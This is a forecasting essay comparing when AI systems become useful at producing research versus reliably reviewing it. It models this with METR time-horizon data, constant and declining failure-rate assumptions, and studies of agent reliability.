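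| Producing takes | Reviewer needs 90% | Reviewer needs 99% | Reviewer needs 99.9% | Order flips at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as long | 5 months later | 18 months later | 31 months later | 79% |
| 60 times as long | 6 months earlier | 8 months later | 21 months later | 96% |
| 333 times as long | 16 months earlier | 2 months earlier | 11 months later | 99.3% |

The table shows when AI reviewers become useful relative to AI producers. Some flaws can be found only by repeating the whole study. In those cases, reviewing takes as long as producing, and a reviewer that needs 99% reliability becomes useful 31 months later than a producer.

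The doubling time changes the size of the gap but not the order. With 60-day projects and a reviewer that needs 99% reliability, the delay is about eight months if horizons double every four months and 13.5 months if they double every seven.

The order also depends on the producer's threshold. If a 1% success rate were enough, perhaps because failures take almost no effort to discard, a useful producer would arrive four months sooner and the order would flip at a reviewer threshold of about 93%.

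### Why the delay may be longer

The constant-failure-rate model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon will be 32% of its 50% horizon, but all the measured shares in the first table are lower. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an early version of METR's original paper, likewise found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a model in which the failure rate can rise or fall during a task. In this model, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is 0.5^((*t*/*H*)^*k*), where *H* is the task length at which the chance of success is 50%. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Hamilton estimated *k* to be below 1 for every AI model, usually between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people.

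Because of this, Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and put *k* for AI agents at about 0.6. With that value, agents do better than his first model implied on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, but worse on shorter ones. Both changes delay useful reviewing relative to useful producing, because the producer attempts tasks well beyond its 50% horizon, while the reviewer must be nearly perfect on tasks well within its own.

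| 60-day projects, one-day reviews | Constant failure rate | Declining failure rate (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon the producer needs for 10% success | 18 days | 8 days |
| 50% horizon the reviewer needs for 90% success | 6.6 days | 23 days |
| 50% horizon the reviewer needs for 99% success | 69 days | 1,160 days |
| Reviewer that needs 90% arrives | 6 months earlier | 6 months later |
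| Reviewer that needs 99% arrives | 8 months later | 29 months later |
| Order flips at | 96% | 82% |

A reviewer that needs 90% now arrives after the producer, although its task is still one sixtieth as long.

OpenAI's internal figures also fit a declining failure rate better than a constant one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Because the second group's tasks are about twice as long, a constant failure rate predicts a success rate of about 21% for them. In March the agents completed 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones, compared with the 5% that a constant failure rate predicts for the longer tasks.

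A rate can decline even if agents don't get better as they work, because some tasks may be easier than others of the same length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run its models for users. METR found similar variation with GPT-5, which always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

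Differences in difficulty between tasks help the producer but hurt the reviewer. A producer that needs a 10% success rate can get all its successes from the easiest tenth of projects, while a reviewer that needs 99% must catch nearly all the hardest flaws too, because it cannot choose which flaws a paper contains.

The size of the delay is very uncertain at high success rates. Hamilton's model fits METR's data about as well as the curve METR uses, but Ord notes that its 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the one from METR's curve. At a four-month doubling time, a reviewer would therefore reach 99% about 17 months later under Hamilton's model. Hamilton estimates that telling such curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

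### Which errors in the horizons matter

Some errors in the horizons would shift both dates without changing the gap between them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that large would make both the producer and the reviewer useful about five months earlier or later.

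Horizons may also be far shorter in real work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that AI models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, compared with METR's figure of several hours for Mythos Preview. If the horizons for producing and reviewing are shorter in real research by the same factor, AI producers and reviewers both become useful later, but the gap between them stays the same. Naam also argues that horizons are growing much more slowly in real work than benchmark trends suggest, which would widen the gap.

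Other evidence points to faster growth. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a METR investigation that found benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If horizon growth sped up by the same factor, the gap would shrink by almost half.

The calculation also treats every doubling of task length as an equal step. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for them. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A 60-day project is far longer than the tasks on which anyone has checked how difficulty grows with length.

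### Finding a flaw is not like completing a task

The time a human takes to review a paper may be a poor measure of how hard its flaw is to find. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) warns that a time horizon is not meaningful where task length barely predicts success. A wrong sign on page 40 may take a day to find because there are 39 other pages to check, yet someone who looks at the right line can see it immediately. A specialist may notice within a minute that a control is missing, even if anyone else would still miss the problem after a month.

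METR doesn't count a search through a huge text as one long task, because many people or AI systems could each search part of it. If reviewing can be split up in the same way, useful AI reviewers may arrive much sooner than the worked comparison suggests.

Suppose a day's review consists of eight separate one-hour checks, and a paper's only fatal flaw lies in one of them. The reviewer will catch the flaw if it gets that check right. Assuming a constant failure rate, it can do this 99% of the time once its 50% horizon is 8.6 days, about four months before the producer becomes useful. If the reviewer instead needed a 99% success rate on the full day, it would become useful eight months after the producer.

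To pass a sound paper, though, the reviewer must get all eight checks right. If each check is 99% reliable, it would still wrongly reject about 8% of sound papers. Dividing the work also helps less with flaws that involve the whole argument, such as an experiment that does not test the paper's claim.

A reviewer must also pass most sound work for its 99% catch rate to be comparable to a producer's success rate. The worked comparison assumes that a reviewer with a 90% success rate correctly judges 90% of flawed papers and 90% of sound ones.

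AI models' judgement may also improve more slowly than their ability to do tasks that can be checked automatically. In METR's November update, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. If the reviewing horizon were a quarter of the producing horizon, reviewing would become useful eight months later than in the worked comparison. But in the same update, METR also had models design new AI evaluations, an open-ended producing task, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. So it's unclear whether reviewing lags behind producing in general or both lag when the answer can't be checked automatically.

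Repeated reviews could shorten the delay. Two reviews that each catch 90% of flaws would together catch 99% if their misses were independent. Under the constant-rate model, a system reaches 90% in a single review almost 14 months before it reaches 99%. But the tests of combined reviewers showed that their misses overlap, and a second review also adds false alarms, so the delay would shrink by less than that.

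Tools are more promising because they can replace a difficult judgement with an easier task. A reviewer that can run the authors' code does not have to judge from the text whether a reported number is right. The same tools may also help producers, so they shorten the delay only if they help reviewers more.

### Reliability can lag behind accuracy

A system can have a high average success rate and still be unreliable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks, using twelve measures designed to be independent of accuracy. They checked whether agents gave the same result when repeating a task, coped with tool failures and reworded instructions, and expressed confidence that matched their performance. They also measured how often agents broke rules and how much harm this did, but left both out of the overall score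 because an average can hide rare disasters.

Models released over 24 months became more accurate, but their overall reliability improved only slightly. This might seem to mean reviewers will reach 99% even later than time horizons suggest.

But reliability in this sense is different from a catch rate. Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2*r* − 1)², where *r* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A reviewer that went from never catching a kind of flaw to catching it half the time would be more useful, but its consistency would fall from 1 to 0.

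METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, because the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. This is compatible with Rabanser and colleagues' result. Hamilton found that more capable models fail less often throughout a task, but their *k* does not get closer to the human value. If that continues, the 99% horizon will keep growing but remain a tiny fraction of the 50% horizon.

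Rabanser and colleagues' results are most relevant to whether people can tell when to trust a reviewer. Suppose a reviewer is right about 90 papers in 100 and flags 20 as uncertain, including nine of the ten it gets wrong. An editor can send those 20 to people and accept its verdict on the other 80, of which 79 are right. If the reviewer's confidence were a poor guide to its accuracy, it would have to be right about almost 99% of all papers to be as useful. Rabanser and colleagues name predictability and consistency as the two areas most in need of research. They tested agents doing tasks other than reviewing papers, so the rate of improvement they found may not apply to reviewers.

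### When the producer needs the reviewer

The worked comparison treats the producer as useful once it succeeds 10% of the time, because someone can pick out its successes. If a proof checker or human expert does this, when the producer becomes useful does not depend on AI reviewers. But if an AI has to pick out the successes, the producer cannot work without people until that AI is good enough.

A reviewer that is right 90% of the time is not reliable enough, even if it is available before the producer. When only 10% of projects are sound, half of the projects it passes will be unsound.

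A 99% threshold may be stricter than necessary, though, because the system also gets better at producing research before it reaches that threshold. Under a constant failure rate, a system that can review at 99% can also complete 55% of the 60-day projects. With that many sound projects, a less accurate reviewer would be enough.

Suppose people are willing to leave the work to the two systems once 95% of the work the reviewer approves is correct. The table shows when the systems reach that point, assuming the same horizon applies to both and the reviewer is equally accurate on sound and flawed work.

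| | Constant failure rate | Declining failure rate (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Time after the producer reaches 10% | 3.5 months | 12 months |
| Producer's success rate by then | 29% | 52% |
| Reviewer's success rate by then | 98% | 95% |

The wait could be longer, because stronger producers tend to make errors that are harder to catch. The calculation leaves that out.

The producer can avoid waiting for a reviewer only if it is right 95% of the time by itself. On the same assumptions, it reaches that level 22 months after it reaches 10% if the failure rate is constant, or about 37 months after if the failure rate declines. The reviewer therefore determines when the two systems can work without people.
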